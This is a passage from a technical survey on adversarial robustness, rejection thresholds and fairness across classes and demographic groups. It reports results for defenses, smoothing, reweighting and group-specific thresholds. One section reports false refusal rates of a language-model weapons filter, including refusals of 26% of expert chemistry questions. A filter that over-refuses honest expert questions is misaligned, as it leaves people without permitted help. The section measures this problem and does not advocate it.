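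Chen and colleagues designed the attacks on their own defense, so an outsider might find stronger ones. The choice of attack matters, since CPR's robust accuracy with detection on the adversarially trained network was 60.7% under AutoAttack alone and 57.4% under the strongest single outer attack. The networks are also weak by current standards.

CPR's benefit was largest on MNIST at a perturbation budget of 0.4, above the 0.3 used in training. Robust accuracy with detection was 90.4% for CPR with standard adversarial training, 86.7% for CPR with TRADES, 75.5% for CCAT and zero for every other method tested.

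At the training budget of 0.3, however, CPR did badly on MNIST under the linear ramp. With standard adversarial training, its total robust loss was 0.295, compared with 0.095 for a confidence threshold on a network trained with TRADES. CPR did worse because attackers could easily force it to refuse images. Without rejection, the TRADES network kept the correct label on 89.3% of images at this budget, but with CPR that share was at most 0.4%.

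The collapse is due to the consistency radius. A change of 0.4 defeated the TRADES network on every test image, so nearly every image must lie within 0.4 of the decision boundary. A change of 0.3 can move such an image to within 0.1 of the boundary, and 0.1 is CPR's consistency radius on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, where the radius is a much smaller fraction of the perturbation budget, plain robust accuracy fell by only about 3 percentage points.

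### Refusal rates of language-model filters

Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, has published refusal rates for filters run on real traffic, and they are far lower than those of the image classifiers. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the company's researchers describe a system that blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It flagged 0.05% of traffic in a shadow deployment, which ran it on real conversations without affecting them. The previous version had a refusal rate of 0.38%.

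The 0.05% includes any refused exchanges that were harmful, so the false refusal rate is at most 0.05%. If one exchange in 10,000 were an attack, the filter would refuse at most about 5 honest exchanges per attack, compared with 500 at the 5% rate common in image research.

Part of the improvement comes from giving flagged exchanges a second check. A classifier that needs little computation screens every exchange, and a more accurate one checks only those the first flags. In one version of the system, about 10% of traffic went to the second classifier. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra computation, but the user still gets an answer unless the second classifier also flags the exchange. Cunningham and colleagues can therefore set the first classifier to flag many more exchanges than they could if it refused users directly.

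The task also differs from rejecting adversarial images. The filter checks both the user's message and the model's reply for harmful content, and a request can be harmful without being disguised. An attacker can rewrite the message completely, so there is no small budget ε and no nearby clean original. Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so they are easy to approve, whereas an image classifier has to choose among similar labels on every input.

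People whose honest questions come close to the forbidden topics face much higher refusal rates. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which introduced the earlier system, reports false positives on 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, and on 26.05% of those in GPQA, which are written to challenge experts. Larger classifiers generally had fewer false positives at the same level of robustness, so the problem may shrink as the filters improve. But the average refusal rate over all traffic would barely change if a filter refused a quarter of the questions from a small group of chemists.

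## Does robustness training protect all classes and groups equally?

Adversarial training protects some classes far better than others, even when each class has the same number of training images. On CIFAR-10, the poorly protected classes also lose the most clean accuracy. Randomized smoothing has the same problem. Developers can narrow these gaps, but doing so often lowers average accuracy.

### Cats and cars

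In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10 twice, once normally and once with adversarial training at the usual L∞ budget of 8/255. The table gives accuracy for five of the ten classes. The normally trained network had a robust accuracy of zero on every class.

| Class | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
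|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 98.2% | 93.9% | 65.7% |
| Ship | 96.5% | 93.6% | 59.2% |
| Deer | 93.9% | 79.2% | 25.3% |
| Dog | 90.0% | 73.1% | 33.6% |
| Cat | 88.7% | 65.2% | 17.3% |

Adversarial training improved accuracy under attack for every class, but by 66 percentage points for cars and only 17 for cats. On clean images, accuracy fell 23.5 points for cats and 4.3 for cars, so the gap between the two grew from 9.5 points to 28.7. Xu and colleagues found similar patterns with a larger network, with L2 attacks, and with TRADES. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, robust accuracy was 61% for the digit 1 and 26% for the digit 8.

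Cats and dogs, the classes with the most errors after ordinary training, also lost the most clean accuracy after adversarial training. But difficulty on clean images doesn't fully explain the differences between classes. After ordinary training, accuracy was almost the same on deer as on horses (93.9% against 94.8%), yet after adversarial training, robust accuracy was 25% on deer and 53% on horses. Croce and colleagues also found that deer were unusually vulnerable to L∞ attacks, but not to L2 attacks, across many robust models.

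### Why harder classes lose more

Xu and colleagues wanted to know whether the gap grows only because adversarial training lowers accuracy in general. They studied two equally common classes with d features each. The easy class has an average of −η on every feature and a standard deviation of σ. The hard class has an average of +η and a larger standard deviation, Kσ, so its examples are more spread out. The best linear classifier adds up the features and a constant b, and chooses the hard class if the total is above zero. For ordinary training, the best constant is b = g(η), where

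$$g(\eta)=\frac{K^2+1}{K^2-1}\,d\eta-K\sqrt{\frac{4d^2\eta^2}{(K^2-1)^2}+d\sigma^2\,\frac{2\log K}{K^2-1}}$$

An attacker with an L∞ budget of ε can move every example ε closer to the other class on each feature. The classifier with the lowest average robust error therefore treats the class averages as ±(η − ε), so its constant is g(η − ε). Since g grows with η, this constant is smaller than g(η), and the classifier assigns fewer inputs to the hard class.

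Suppose there is one feature, with averages of −2 and +2, standard deviations of 1 and 2, and a budget of 1. The formula then puts the boundary at −0.34 for ordinary training and at +0.24 for robust training, which gives the following error rates:

| | Easy class | Hard class | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean inputs, ordinary boundary | 4.8% | 12.1% | 8.5% |
| Clean inputs, robust boundary | 1.3% | 18.9% | 10.1% |
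| Attacked inputs, ordinary boundary | 25.5% | 25.1% | 25.3% |
| Attacked inputs, robust boundary | 10.8% | 35.2% | 23.0% |

Robust training lowers the average error under attack by about 2 points, but it raises the hard class's error, even under attack. The attack pushes examples of both classes into the space between them. Because the easy class is compact, more of its examples end up in any given part of that space. Labeling the space as the easy class therefore prevents more errors than it causes.

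In this model the easy class gains clean accuracy, whereas on CIFAR-10 every class lost some. Xu and colleagues explain the difference with a second model that adds many weak features. Each weak feature helps a little on clean inputs, but an attacker can reverse it, so a robust classifier ignores them all. Both classes then lose clean accuracy, and the hard class loses more. The proofs are about linear classifiers and normally distributed data, so they show how a gap can arise but don't establish that the gap between cats and cars has this cause.

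### Smoothing and shrinking regions

Xu and colleagues also tested randomized smoothing on CIFAR-10 and found high error rates on cats and dogs and low ones on cars and ships. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, measured how the gap between classes changes with the noise level σ, using the same σ in training and in the vote. The average certified radius counts misclassified images as having a radius of zero.

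| σ | Least accurate class | Most accurate class | Average certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67.8% | 93.4% | 0.28 |
| 0.25 | 55.4% | 89.2% | 0.42 |
| 0.50 | 42.4% | 81.9% | 0.51 |
| 1.00 | 20.8% | 72.8% | 0.50 |

The gap doubles from about 26 points at σ = 0.12 to 52 at σ = 1.00. Raising σ from 0.50 to 1.00 halves the accuracy of the worst class without increasing the average radius. At σ = 1.00, cats are the worst class and ships the best.

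Mohapatra and colleagues propose an explanation based on the decision region of a class, the set of inputs that receive its label. Near the edge of an enclosed region, more than half of an input's noisy copies can fall outside it, so the vote gives the input a different label and the region shrinks.

Suppose a classifier gives label A to every number between −1 and 1, and label B to all others. With σ = 1, the smoothed classifier gives label A only between about −0.93 and 0.93. With σ = 1.4, this region shrinks to between about −0.48 and 0.48. Above σ = 1.48 it disappears, because most noisy copies of even the midpoint, 0, fall outside the original interval. The effect is stronger in more dimensions. With σ = 0.25, a ball-shaped region in the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10 images disappears if its radius is less than about 13.9.

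Classes whose regions are enclosed by others therefore lose accuracy first, as neighboring regions expand into their space. Mohapatra and colleagues proved that this shrinking occurs for bounded regions and for regions that are open on one side. It is harder to establish whether the cat region of a real network has either kind of shape.

Training with noise narrows the accuracy gap between classes but doesn't remove it. When Mohapatra and colleagues smoothed a CIFAR-10 network trained without noise, using σ = 0.50, more than three quarters of the classes had an accuracy of zero while one had 98%. When the network was trained with noise, class accuracies ranged from 42% to 82%. They argue that some bias remains because training and smoothing have different objectives. Training optimizes how the network labels individual noisy copies, but doesn't account for how the later vote will move the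 boundaries again.

### Classes are not groups of people

In CIFAR-10, the classes are the labels a classifier can assign, and a wrong label doesn't harm the animal or vehicle pictured. Members of a social group are usually spread across several classes. For example, a system that estimates age from a photograph has age ranges as its classes, and each range contains people of every race and gender. Equal accuracy for all age ranges wouldn't guarantee equal accuracy for men and women.

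Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Through Robustness*, compare groups by how far their members lie from the decision boundary. For a group P and a distance τ, they compute the share of members that the classifier labels correctly and that lie more than τ from the boundary:

$$\hat I_P(\tau)=\frac{\big|\{(x,y)\in P:\; d(x)>\tau,\; \hat y=y\}\big|}{|P|}$$

Here d(x) is the distance from x to the boundary and ŷ is the classifier's label. If this share is much lower for one group, an attacker with a budget of τ can succeed against a larger share of its members. Nanda and colleagues call this difference robustness bias. It can exist even when clean accuracy is the same for every group. In their illustration, two classifiers label every example correctly, but an attacker can succeed against 70% of one subgroup and 30% of another with the first classifier, and against 30% of each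 with the second.

Nanda and colleagues tested networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and two collections of face photographs, Adience and UTKFace. They report that some subgroups were less robust in almost all cases, including some where the subgroups were defined by race or gender. In one example from UTKFace, a change with an L2 length of 0.5 altered the predicted age group of a Black woman but not that of a white man. One pair of pictures doesn't show how often this happens. They also caution that guessing age from a face is a flawed task.

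Nanda and colleagues can't compute these distances exactly for large networks, so they estimate an upper limit with two attacks and a lower limit with randomized smoothing. If the attacks search less well on one group's images, that group will look more robust than it is.

The existence of robustness bias doesn't show that adversarial training causes or worsens it. The 2026 results on income prediction discussed below suggest that the answer depends on the measure.

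### Reweighting hard classes

The simplest remedy is to give hard classes a larger weight in the training loss. Resampling, which shows the network more examples from those classes, has the same effect on the average loss. In the 2021 workshop paper *Trade-off Between Accuracy, Robustness, and Fairness of Deep Classifiers*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues adjusted the weights repeatedly during training, raising a class's weight by 0.1% when its accuracy was below average and lowering it by 0.1% when it was above. The table gives their results for adversarial training on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy measured under a ten-step attack.

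| Network | Average clean accuracy | Worst class, clean | Average robust accuracy | Worst class, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56 | 79.8% | 51.9% | 47.8% | 16.3% |
| ResNet-56, reweighted | 76.5% | 70.5% | 39.2% | 27.0% |
| Wide ResNet | 86.3% | 74.9% | 43.8% | 17.5% |
| Wide ResNet, reweighted | 80.7% | 77.7% | 34.3% | 20.9% |

On the smaller network, the worst class gained 19 points on clean images and 11 under attack, while average robust accuracy fell by 9. On the larger one, average robust accuracy fell by about as much, but the worst class gained only 3 points under attack. The gap between the best and worst classes narrowed mainly because the best fell from 68.2% to 46.5%. Reweighting had a similar effect on a Wide ResNet trained without adversarial training, where the worst class stayed at 89.0% and the best fell from 98.0% to 94.6%. Benz and colleagues concluded from such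 results that there is a triangular trade-off between accuracy, robustness and fairness.

Their method reweights the whole loss of a class, but a robust error can arise in two ways. The classifier may mislabel the clean image, or it may label the clean image correctly and fail under attack, which Xu and colleagues call a boundary error. Xu and colleagues' method, Fair Robust Learning (FRL), gives each class a separate weight for each kind of error. A weight increases when the class's rate of that error exceeds the average by more than a set margin, for example 5 percentage points.

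Reweighting worked well for clean errors but poorly for boundary errors. When Xu and colleagues raised the weight on boundary errors for the deer class to as much as 4.5 times that of other classes, boundary errors fell, but a rise in clean errors offset most of the improvement.

### Larger budgets for hard classes

FRL can also train hard classes against stronger attacks. If the model makes too many boundary errors on deer, the developer raises the perturbation budget for deer images, up to 16/255. Unlike reweighting, this reduced boundary errors on deer without raising clean errors. The table compares the methods on ResNet-18, with robust accuracy measured with a 20-step attack at 8/255. The worst class can differ between columns.

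| Dataset and training | Average clean accuracy | Worst class, clean | Average robust accuracy | Worst class, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 84.5% | 66.2% | 43.6% | 17.3% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES (strong setting) | 80.4% | 60.9% | 50.7% | 22.4% |
| CIFAR-10, FRL with reweighting | 84.0% | 77.5% | 42.4% | 26.7% |
| CIFAR-10, FRL with larger budgets | 83.1% | 75.1% | 48.1% | 24.5% |
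| CIFAR-10, FRL with both | 83.0% | 73.2% | 47.3% | 30.5% |
| SVHN, adversarial training | 90.6% | 80.2% | 53.6% | 26.3% |
| SVHN, FRL with both | 92.3% | 87.2% | 56.1% | 36.0% |

With both changes, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by 13 points for the worst class and by nearly 4 points on average, while average clean accuracy fell by 1.5 points. On SVHN, all four figures improved.

FRL with both changes appears to have almost no downside compared with standard adversarial training, but its average robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 3.4 percentage points below that of TRADES. On a larger network, the worst class's accuracy under attack improved from 21.2% to 32.9%, but the average fell by a percentage point instead of rising.

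### More training data

Croce and colleagues found that extra training data eased the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. They also found that the more robust CIFAR-10 models on the RobustBench leaderboard generally had a smaller spread between classes, which seems to contradict the idea that robustness and fairness conflict. One exception was MART, a variant of adversarial training, which had a noticeably larger spread than other methods with a similar robust accuracy of about 57%.

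This result is weaker than it sounds because their measure of spread divides the standard deviation of robust accuracy across classes by the average. If the standard deviation stays at 18 points while the average rises from 45% to 65%, the measure falls from 0.40 to 0.28, even though the classes differ as much as before. The models compared also differ in architecture and training method as well as data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of extra data on the worst class.

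Training on generated data can leave very large gaps between classes. *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) started one experiment from a network trained on 50 million generated images. After smoothing, the network correctly labeled 64.8% of test images from Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, but only 26% in the worst class. At a certified L2 radius of 0.15, overall accuracy was 37.2% and worst-class accuracy was 2%. The experiment has no matching network trained without the generated images, so the data may still have helped.

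### Penalizing the worst class directly

Other methods make the worst class part of the training objective. Those published since FRL include CFA, which adapts the strength of the training attack to each class, and WAT, which optimizes robustness on the worst class. *GF-Score* (2026) lists both and introduces a way to measure gaps between classes without retraining or attacking a model.

Jin and colleagues developed such a penalty for smoothed classifiers. It uses the confusion matrix, a table whose entry in row i and column j is the share of class j that the classifier labels i. With zeros on the diagonal, each column adds up to the error rate of one class, so the largest column sum is the worst-class error. The worst-class error depends on only one class at a time, so they instead penalize the matrix's largest singular value, which is the maximum factor by which the matrix can stretch a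 vector. They call it the largest eigenvalue but compute the singular value. With two classes, it equals the worst-class error. With ten, the worst-class error is at most √10 (about 3.2) times the singular value, and the two were nearly equal in simulations with random matrices.

The training procedure calculates how strongly each kind of mistake affects this value. If mistaking cats for dogs affects it most, that mistake gets the largest extra penalty. Jin and colleagues took smoothed networks that Cohen and colleagues had already trained and applied this procedure for ten passes over the training data. They compared the result with FRL, CFA, WAT and a 2024 method called FAAL. Each figure in the table is the share of CIFAR-10 images that the network labels correctly with at least the stated certified radius.

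| Further training | σ = 0.25, radius 0.25: all classes | Worst class | σ = 0.5, radius 0.5: all classes | Worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0% | 32% | 41.4% | 14% |
| FRL | 59.4% | 34% | 41.4% | 16% |
| CFA | 60.6% | 32% | 40.8% | 18% |
| WAT | 59.2% | 34% | 41.0% | 18% |
| FAAL | 60.2% | 36% | 40.2% | 16% |
| Singular-value penalty | 60.0% | 42% | 41.2% | 20% |

The new penalty gave the best results on the worst class and hardly changed the overall figures. However, the test used only 50 images per class, so the largest gain, from 32% to 42%, is a difference of five images. Many of the differences between methods are only one or two images.

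On Tiny-ImageNet, the penalty raised accuracy on the worst class from 26% to 32% without certification and from 2% to 4% with certification at radius 0.15, while overall accuracy again barely changed. Jin and colleagues identified the worst class before the extra training and measured the same class afterward, so a different class may have been the worst by then.

### A fairness budget for groups of people

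Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, tested adversarial training on groups of people rather than classes. The groups were men and women, as recorded in the data. They used the Adult Income dataset, with 45,222 records, and trained classifiers to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year without receiving the person's sex as an input. The attacker could change six numerical features, including age and hours worked, by up to 0.3 standard deviations each.

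During adversarial training, their method limits the difference between the average predicted probabilities for men and women on attacked inputs. The square of this difference must not exceed τ, so τ = 0.015 allows a gap of about 12 percentage points. The training procedure increases the penalty whenever the classifier exceeds the limit.

The table gives averages over three runs. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on high earners and the accuracy on everyone else. The demographic parity gap is the share of men predicted to be high earners minus the share of women. The equal opportunity gap is the same difference calculated only among actual high earners.

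| Classifier and training | Balanced accuracy, clean | Balanced accuracy, attacked | Demographic parity gap, attacked | Equal opportunity gap, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, ordinary | 76.5% | 64.1% | 23.9 points | 14.0 points |
| Logistic regression, adversarial | 74.0% | 71.9% | 19.2 points | 16.1 points |
| Logistic regression, adversarial with τ = 0.015 | 69.1% | 67.3% | 9.2 points | −2.7 points |
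| Small neural network, ordinary | 78.3% | 62.8% | 24.2 points | 6.4 points |
| Small neural network, adversarial | 77.5% | 74.2% | 18.9 points | 9.9 points |
| Small neural network, adversarial with τ = 0.015 | 74.3% | 71.1% | 9.6 points | −9.8 points |

Whether adversarial training appears to help or harm fairness depends on which gap is measured and whether the data are attacked. Adversarial training alone prevented most of the increase in the demographic parity gap that the attack would otherwise have caused. On clean data, that gap was between 18 and 19 points for both classifiers, with or without adversarial training. The equal opportunity gap on clean data rose from 12.2 to 17.3 points for logistic regression, although results varied by almost 5 points between runs.

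The budget of 0.015 halved the demographic parity gap under attack and lowered balanced accuracy by 3 to 5 points. Stricter budgets lowered it further. At τ = 0.005, logistic regression nearly eliminated the gap, but its balanced accuracy under attack was 59.0%, below the 64.1% from ordinary training.

The limit also reversed the equal opportunity gap, so that high-earning women were more likely than high-earning men to get the correct prediction. For example, suppose 300 of 1,000 men and 100 of 1,000 women are high earners. A classifier that correctly identifies 100 high earners in each group and makes no other positive predictions has a demographic parity gap of zero, but it finds every high-earning woman and only a third of the high-earning men. Rivas and Frank proved that a demographic parity gap of zero is compatible with any equal opportunity gap, from complete disadvantage for one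 group to complete disadvantage for the other.

Most of the improvement in demographic parity came from fewer positive predictions for men. On clean data, the budget lowered logistic regression's rate of high-earner predictions by 8.4 percentage points for men and raised it by only 1.0 point for women. If a positive prediction led to a loan, women would have gained little from the smaller gap.

The training attack was weaker than its stated size suggests, because its ten steps could move a feature by at most 0.1 standard deviations. Rivas and Frank also didn't test the same fairness limit without adversarial training, so the experiment can't show whether fairness requires a larger trade-off when a model is also trained to be robust.

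### Is the three-way trade-off unavoidable?

No general theorem in this work shows that accuracy, robustness and fairness must conflict. Rivas and Frank's theorem is about how two fairness measures relate. Xu and colleagues' theorem shows that, for their artificial data, the linear classifier with the lowest average robust error favors the easy class.

The second result implies a limited trade-off. If a classifier already has the lowest possible average robust error, any fairer classifier of the same type must have an average robust error at least as high. In the example with one feature, the ordinary boundary at −0.34 gives both classes an error of about 25% under attack, while the robust boundary lowers the average to 23.0%. Nearly equal protection therefore raises the average robust error by about 2 percentage points.

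Trained neural networks rarely reach the lowest possible error on new images, so they can often improve in several respects at once. On SVHN, FRL raised both average and worst-class accuracy, on clean images and under attack. This one case shows that changing the training method in practice does not always improve one of these measures at the expense of another.

The triangular trade-off of Benz and colleagues seems to be a common pattern whose size depends on how developers train the network. Their reweighting lowered average robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 9 points, while FRL with both changes raised it by nearly 4 compared with standard adversarial training and gave the worst class a larger gain under attack. The two results aren't strictly comparable because the networks and attacks differ, but Benz and colleagues' method probably caused much of the loss they measured.

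## Does a rejection threshold fall equally on all groups?

A single rejection threshold can reject far more clean inputs from one group than from another, even if the classifier never sees which group anyone belongs to. This happens when the classifier is less confident about one group's inputs. Rejection can also widen the accuracy gap between groups, and it sometimes makes the classifier's labels for one group less reliable.

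### One threshold, two distributions of scores

Suppose a classifier rejects every input with a confidence score s(x) below τ. The false rejection rate of group g is then

$$\varphi_g(\tau)=\Pr\big(s(x)<\tau \mid x \text{ is clean and from group } g\big)$$

Applying the same threshold τ to everyone gives equal rejection rates only if the same share of each group's scores lies below τ. For example, if the clean scores of groups A and B follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and averages of 2.05 and 1.28, a threshold of 0 rejects 2% of clean inputs from A and 10% from B. The two curves mostly overlap because their averages differ by less than one standard deviation. But the threshold cuts off only the lower tail of each curve, where a small shift can multiply the rejection rate.

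Groups with few training examples are particularly at risk of having more of their inputs rejected. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) explains that predictions tend to be more uncertain for under-represented groups, so abstaining on uncertain cases can amplify existing disparities. Robust training can add to the problem if it lowers confidence more for some groups than for others.

The size of the gap depends on how one divides people into groups. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) examined models that predict how students will answer questions, with a threshold that made the models abstain on about 20% of cases. The abstention rate was between 19% and 22% for every gender category, but it was 15 to 18% for students in school years 5 to 8 and 22 to 29% for those in years 9 to 11. The paper attributes this difference to the harder mathematics that older students study, and doesn't consider it unfair.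 That explanation is plausible, but confirming it would require comparing the two age groups on equally hard questions.

### When abstaining makes a group's labels worse

In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2021), Erik Jones, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues studied ordinary errors, with no attacker. They raised the confidence threshold step by step, which lowers coverage, and measured each group's accuracy on the inputs that the model still labeled.

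They used five datasets. The tasks were to recognize hair color (CelebA), types of bird (Waterbirds), toxic comments (CivilComments), the logical relation between two sentences (MultiNLI), and pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, in chest X-rays (CheXpert-device). Each dataset contains a feature that often accompanies a label without being a reliable sign of it. Doctors often treat pleural effusion with a chest drain, for example, so a model may learn to look for the drain instead of the fluid. It then does badly on patients who have the condition but no drain yet, the ones who still need treatment.

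Jones and colleagues found that raising the threshold reliably increased average accuracy on all five datasets, but did not reliably increase accuracy in the worst group. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy fell. On Waterbirds, CheXpert-device and CivilComments it sometimes fell and sometimes rose, but never by more than 10 percentage points until coverage was very low. On MultiNLI it rose slowly, and reached 80% only at very low coverage. One might have expected rejection to help the worst group most, because wrong answers are most common there and the rise in average accuracy means that the model rejected wrong answers at a higher rate than correct ones.

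The models were too confident in their wrong answers, especially in the worst groups, whether confidence was measured by the highest label probability or by a method based on dropout.

These datasets show what can go wrong, but not how often. They all contain misleading features, and Jones and colleagues strengthened the one in the X-ray data by leaving out some images.

### The margin explanation

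The explanation uses a quantity called the margin, M. It equals the model's confidence when the label is correct and minus that confidence when the label is wrong, on a scale where 0 means a toss-up between two labels. With a threshold τ, the model gives correct labels to inputs with M ≥ τ and wrong labels to those with M ≤ −τ, and rejects everything in between. Accuracy on accepted inputs is therefore

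$$A(\tau)=\frac{\Pr(M\ge\tau)}{\Pr(M\ge\tau)+\Pr(M\le-\tau)}$$

The table gives the result for three groups whose margins follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1.

| Average margin of the group | Accuracy without rejection | Accuracy on accepted inputs, τ = 1 | Inputs accepted, τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 84% | 96% | 52% |
| 0.2 | 58% | 65% | 33% |
| −0.3 | 38% | 29% | 34% |

The threshold helps the first two groups but widens the gap between them from 26 percentage points to 31. It harms the third group, because more of that group's curve lies below −1 than above 1. If this group makes up 10% of all inputs and the first group the other 90%, the harm doesn't show up in overall accuracy, which rises from about 80% to 91%.

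Jones and colleagues proved that raising the threshold improves a group's accuracy on accepted inputs if its accuracy without rejection is at least 50%, and lowers it otherwise. The proof holds for a broad family of margin distributions that includes the bell curve. A large demographic group may rarely fall below 50% as a whole, but part of it can, such as the patients with untreated pleural effusion.

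The rule suggests equalizing accuracy between groups before adding a threshold. Jones and colleagues tested this with group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which trains the model to minimize the loss of the group whose loss is currently highest. When the groups had similar accuracy without rejection, a threshold improved their accuracy at roughly the same rate. Group DRO needs a list of the relevant groups and a group label for every training example, though not for new inputs.

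### Equal by which measure?

When there is an attacker, lowering one group's threshold also means rejecting fewer attacks on that group. In the earlier example, a common threshold of 0 rejects 2% of clean inputs in group A and 10% in group B. If the scores of attacked inputs follow a bell curve with an average of −0.84 and a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, the common threshold rejects 80% of attacks in each.

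To compare accuracy on accepted inputs, suppose each group has 1,000 clean and 100 attacked inputs, and every accepted attack gets a wrong label. Suppose also that the classifier mislabels 20 of the clean inputs it accepts from A. For B, suppose it mislabels 75 of them at a threshold of −0.77, 45 at 0 and 22 at 0.44.

| Group and threshold | Clean inputs rejected | Attacked inputs rejected | Accuracy on accepted inputs |
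|---|---|---|---|
| A, threshold 0 | 2% | 80% | 96.0% |
| B, threshold 0 | 10% | 80% | 92.9% |
| B, threshold −0.77 | 2% | 53% | 88.1% |
| B, threshold 0.44 | 20% | 90% | 96.0% |

Each of the three thresholds for B makes the groups equal on only one measure. With the common threshold, the classifier detects attacks equally well in both groups but rejects five times as many clean inputs from B as from A. Lowering B's threshold to −0.77 equalizes false rejections, but the number of accepted attacks from B rises from 20 to 47. Raising it to 0.44 instead equalizes accuracy on accepted inputs, but the classifier then rejects a fifth of B's clean inputs.

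If the system checks identities, an accepted attack from B may mean someone has impersonated a member of B. The lower threshold would then lead to fewer refusals for people in B but also leave them more exposed to fraud.

A developer could also equalize false rejections by raising A's threshold until the classifier rejects 10% of clean inputs from each group. This detects more attacks on A, but it rejects 80 more clean inputs from A and does not help B.

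The conflict arises because each group has only one threshold to set, but three measures have to match between groups. All three can match only if the score separates correct answers from errors and attacks equally well in both groups, and moving a threshold doesn't change the score.

The measure to prioritize depends partly on how common attacks are. If one input in 10,000 is an attack, lowering B's threshold to −0.77 prevents about 3,000 false rejections for each additional attack it lets through.

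### Separate thresholds for groups or classes

The most direct way to equalize one chosen measure across groups is to set a separate threshold for each group. This requires the system to know the group of every person whose input it judges, and the developer to have clean examples from each group. With 200 clean examples from a group, a threshold meant to reject 2% of them will typically miss that rate by about one percentage point. Narrower groups leave fewer examples for setting each threshold, but broad groups can hide gaps within them. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) criticizes existing abstention methods for usually checking fairness only between broad groups.

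An attacker may also exploit the difference between thresholds. If people state their own group, the attacker can claim to belong to the group with the most lenient threshold.

Class-specific thresholds don't need group labels, because each threshold depends on the label the classifier predicts. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier uses them to reject about 5% of clean images for each predicted label. This keeps it from rejecting clean images labelled "cat" much more often than those labelled "ship", but equal rates across labels don't ensure equal rates across groups of people, such as men and women. An informed attacker can also aim for the label with the most lenient threshold.

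### A comparison with deepfake detection

Deepfake detectors, which judge whether a picture of a face is real or fake, can also make more errors on one group than another. A false positive, which flags an authentic picture as fake, is similar to rejecting a clean input. *Toward Calibrated, Fair, and accurate Deepfake Detection* (Brown and Russell, 2026) cites a 2021 measurement by Trinh and Liu in which one detector's false positive rate was 14.0% for women and 7.7% for men.

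In *FYC*, Ezeakunne, Olabamipe and colleagues (2026) tried to correct such gaps in four existing detectors. They first retrained each detector briefly with a penalty on differences between groups in the suspicion scores it gave real pictures. They then chose a threshold for each of six groups, defined by gender and skin tone, that maximized the detection rate minus the false positive rate.

Separate thresholds alone had mixed results. Ezeakunne and colleagues measured the largest gap between groups in false positive rate or detection rate, whichever was greater. Separate thresholds reduced this gap from 17.6 to 9.9 percentage points for one detector but increased it from 9.6 to 9.9 for another. Adding the retraining reduced it to 8.8 and 5.8 points. Overall false positive rates also fell, from 20.1% to 3.4% and from 11.0% to 2.4%. Retraining can improve the detector's scores, whereas a new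 threshold only changes the cutoff applied to them.

Brown and Russell had less success with group thresholds. They divided faces into 14 groups by gender and ethnicity, as predicted by another network, and used a validation set to choose thresholds that maximized accuracy in the worst group. On the test images, the gap in false positive rates for a small detector grew from 5.7 to 15.9 points, and worst-group accuracy fell from 91.7% to 89.9%. The thresholds apparently suited the validation images better than the test images.

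The main method needs no group labels. A small network adjusts the detector's score using a numerical description of the face produced by a face-recognition system. The method raised the same detector's worst-group accuracy to 94.0%, while the gap in false positive rates barely changed, at 5.4 points. On a larger detector, worst-group accuracy also rose, but the gap in false positive rates widened from 5.3 to 6.3 points.

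### Training scores that mean the same in every group

*Fair Selective Classification via Sufficiency* (2021) tries to make a given confidence score equally trustworthy for everyone. Let Y be the true label, 0 or 1, let D be the person's group, and let R be the score for label 1. The score is calibrated by group if

$$\Pr(Y=1\mid R=r,\,D=d)=r\quad\text{for every group } d$$

In every group, 90% of inputs with a score of 0.9 must then have the true label 1. The paper proves that with such a score, raising the confidence threshold improves accuracy on accepted inputs in every group. A label's confidence equals its probability of being correct, so rejecting the least confident labels raises the average accuracy of the rest.

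Even when a classifier's confidence is accurate in every group, a single threshold can falsely reject more inputs from one group than from another. Suppose the classifier is either 95% or 60% confident in each prediction, and its predictions are correct at those rates in both groups. It is 95% confident on 90% of inputs from group A, but on only 50% from group B. A threshold of 80% gives both groups an accuracy of 95% on accepted inputs, but it rejects 10% of inputs from A and 50% from B.

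To approach calibration by group, the method trains the network to produce features Φ(X) for which the group provides no further information about the label. This condition is called sufficiency. The training objective is

$$\min_\theta\; L(\hat y,y)+\lambda\, I\big(Y;D\mid\Phi(X)\big)$$

L is the ordinary loss, and I measures how much knowing the group would help predict the label once the features are known. The training procedure estimates an upper bound on I by fitting a separate predictor to each group. It then compares the performance of the predictor for an example's own group with that of a randomly chosen group's predictor. If the features are sufficient, the choice of predictor makes no difference. One joint classifier gives the final labels, so the method needs group labels in training but not for new inputs.

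The table gives two measures over all levels of coverage. The accuracy score is the area under the curve of accuracy against coverage. Precision is the share of positive predictions that are correct, and the precision gap is the area between the two groups' precision curves.

| Dataset (groups) | Accuracy score, ordinary training | Accuracy score, sufficiency | Precision gap, ordinary training | Precision gap, group DRO | Precision gap, sufficiency |
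|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (sex) | 0.931 | 0.887 | 0.220 | 0.116 | 0.021 |
| CelebA (gender) | 0.852 | 0.975 | 0.094 | 0.018 | 0.013 |
| CivilComments (mention of Christianity) | 0.888 | 0.943 | 0.026 | 0.013 | 0.010 |
| CheXpert-device (support device) | 0.929 | 0.934 | 0.064 | 0.080 | 0.031 |

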